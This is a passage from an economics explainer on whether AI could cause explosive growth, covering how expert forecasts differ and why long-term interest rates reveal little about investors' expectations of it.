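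The low figures come from treating AI as a useful tool that people adopt, and the high ones from assuming it can replace people in most work. Most of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about AI, and a better estimate of B would not show which are right.

The median forecast from a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel falls between these extremes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to have an effect by 2040 comparable to a "technology of the century". Even an effect that large need not mean faster growth. Electricity transformed the twentieth century, but US income per person still grew by about 2% a year.

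### What could interest rates reveal?

Interest rates might reflect what investors expect, since investors lose money if they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. In the simplest textbook model, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their consumption. If impatience is 1% a year and consumption is expected to grow by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that consumption would grow by 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

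Investors are never certain, though, and this makes interest rates much less informative. Suppose consumption will grow by 2% a year for the next 20 years, and then by either 2% or 30% a year for the ten years after that. The table shows the interest rate on a 30-year loan for different probabilities of 30% growth.

| Chance of explosive growth in the third decade | 30-year interest rate after inflation |
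|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the long-term interest rate by only a third of a percentage point. If the explosion happens, lenders will be so rich that repayment hardly matters to them, so they value the loan mainly by what it would be worth if the explosion doesn't happen. Low long-term rates would be strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but wouldn't show whether investors put the chance at zero or at 10%, Davidson's lower limit.

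Many other things move interest rates by a third of a point. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that bond yields were rising, but the IMF was also forecasting global inflation of 4.7% and warning about mounting debt. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, even if the investment later disappointed. The textbook rule also relates interest rates to growth in consumption rather than GWP. If the owners of AI companies reinvested nearly everything, GWP could grow explosively while most people's consumption rose much more slowly, and interest rates would rise less in advance than the table suggests.
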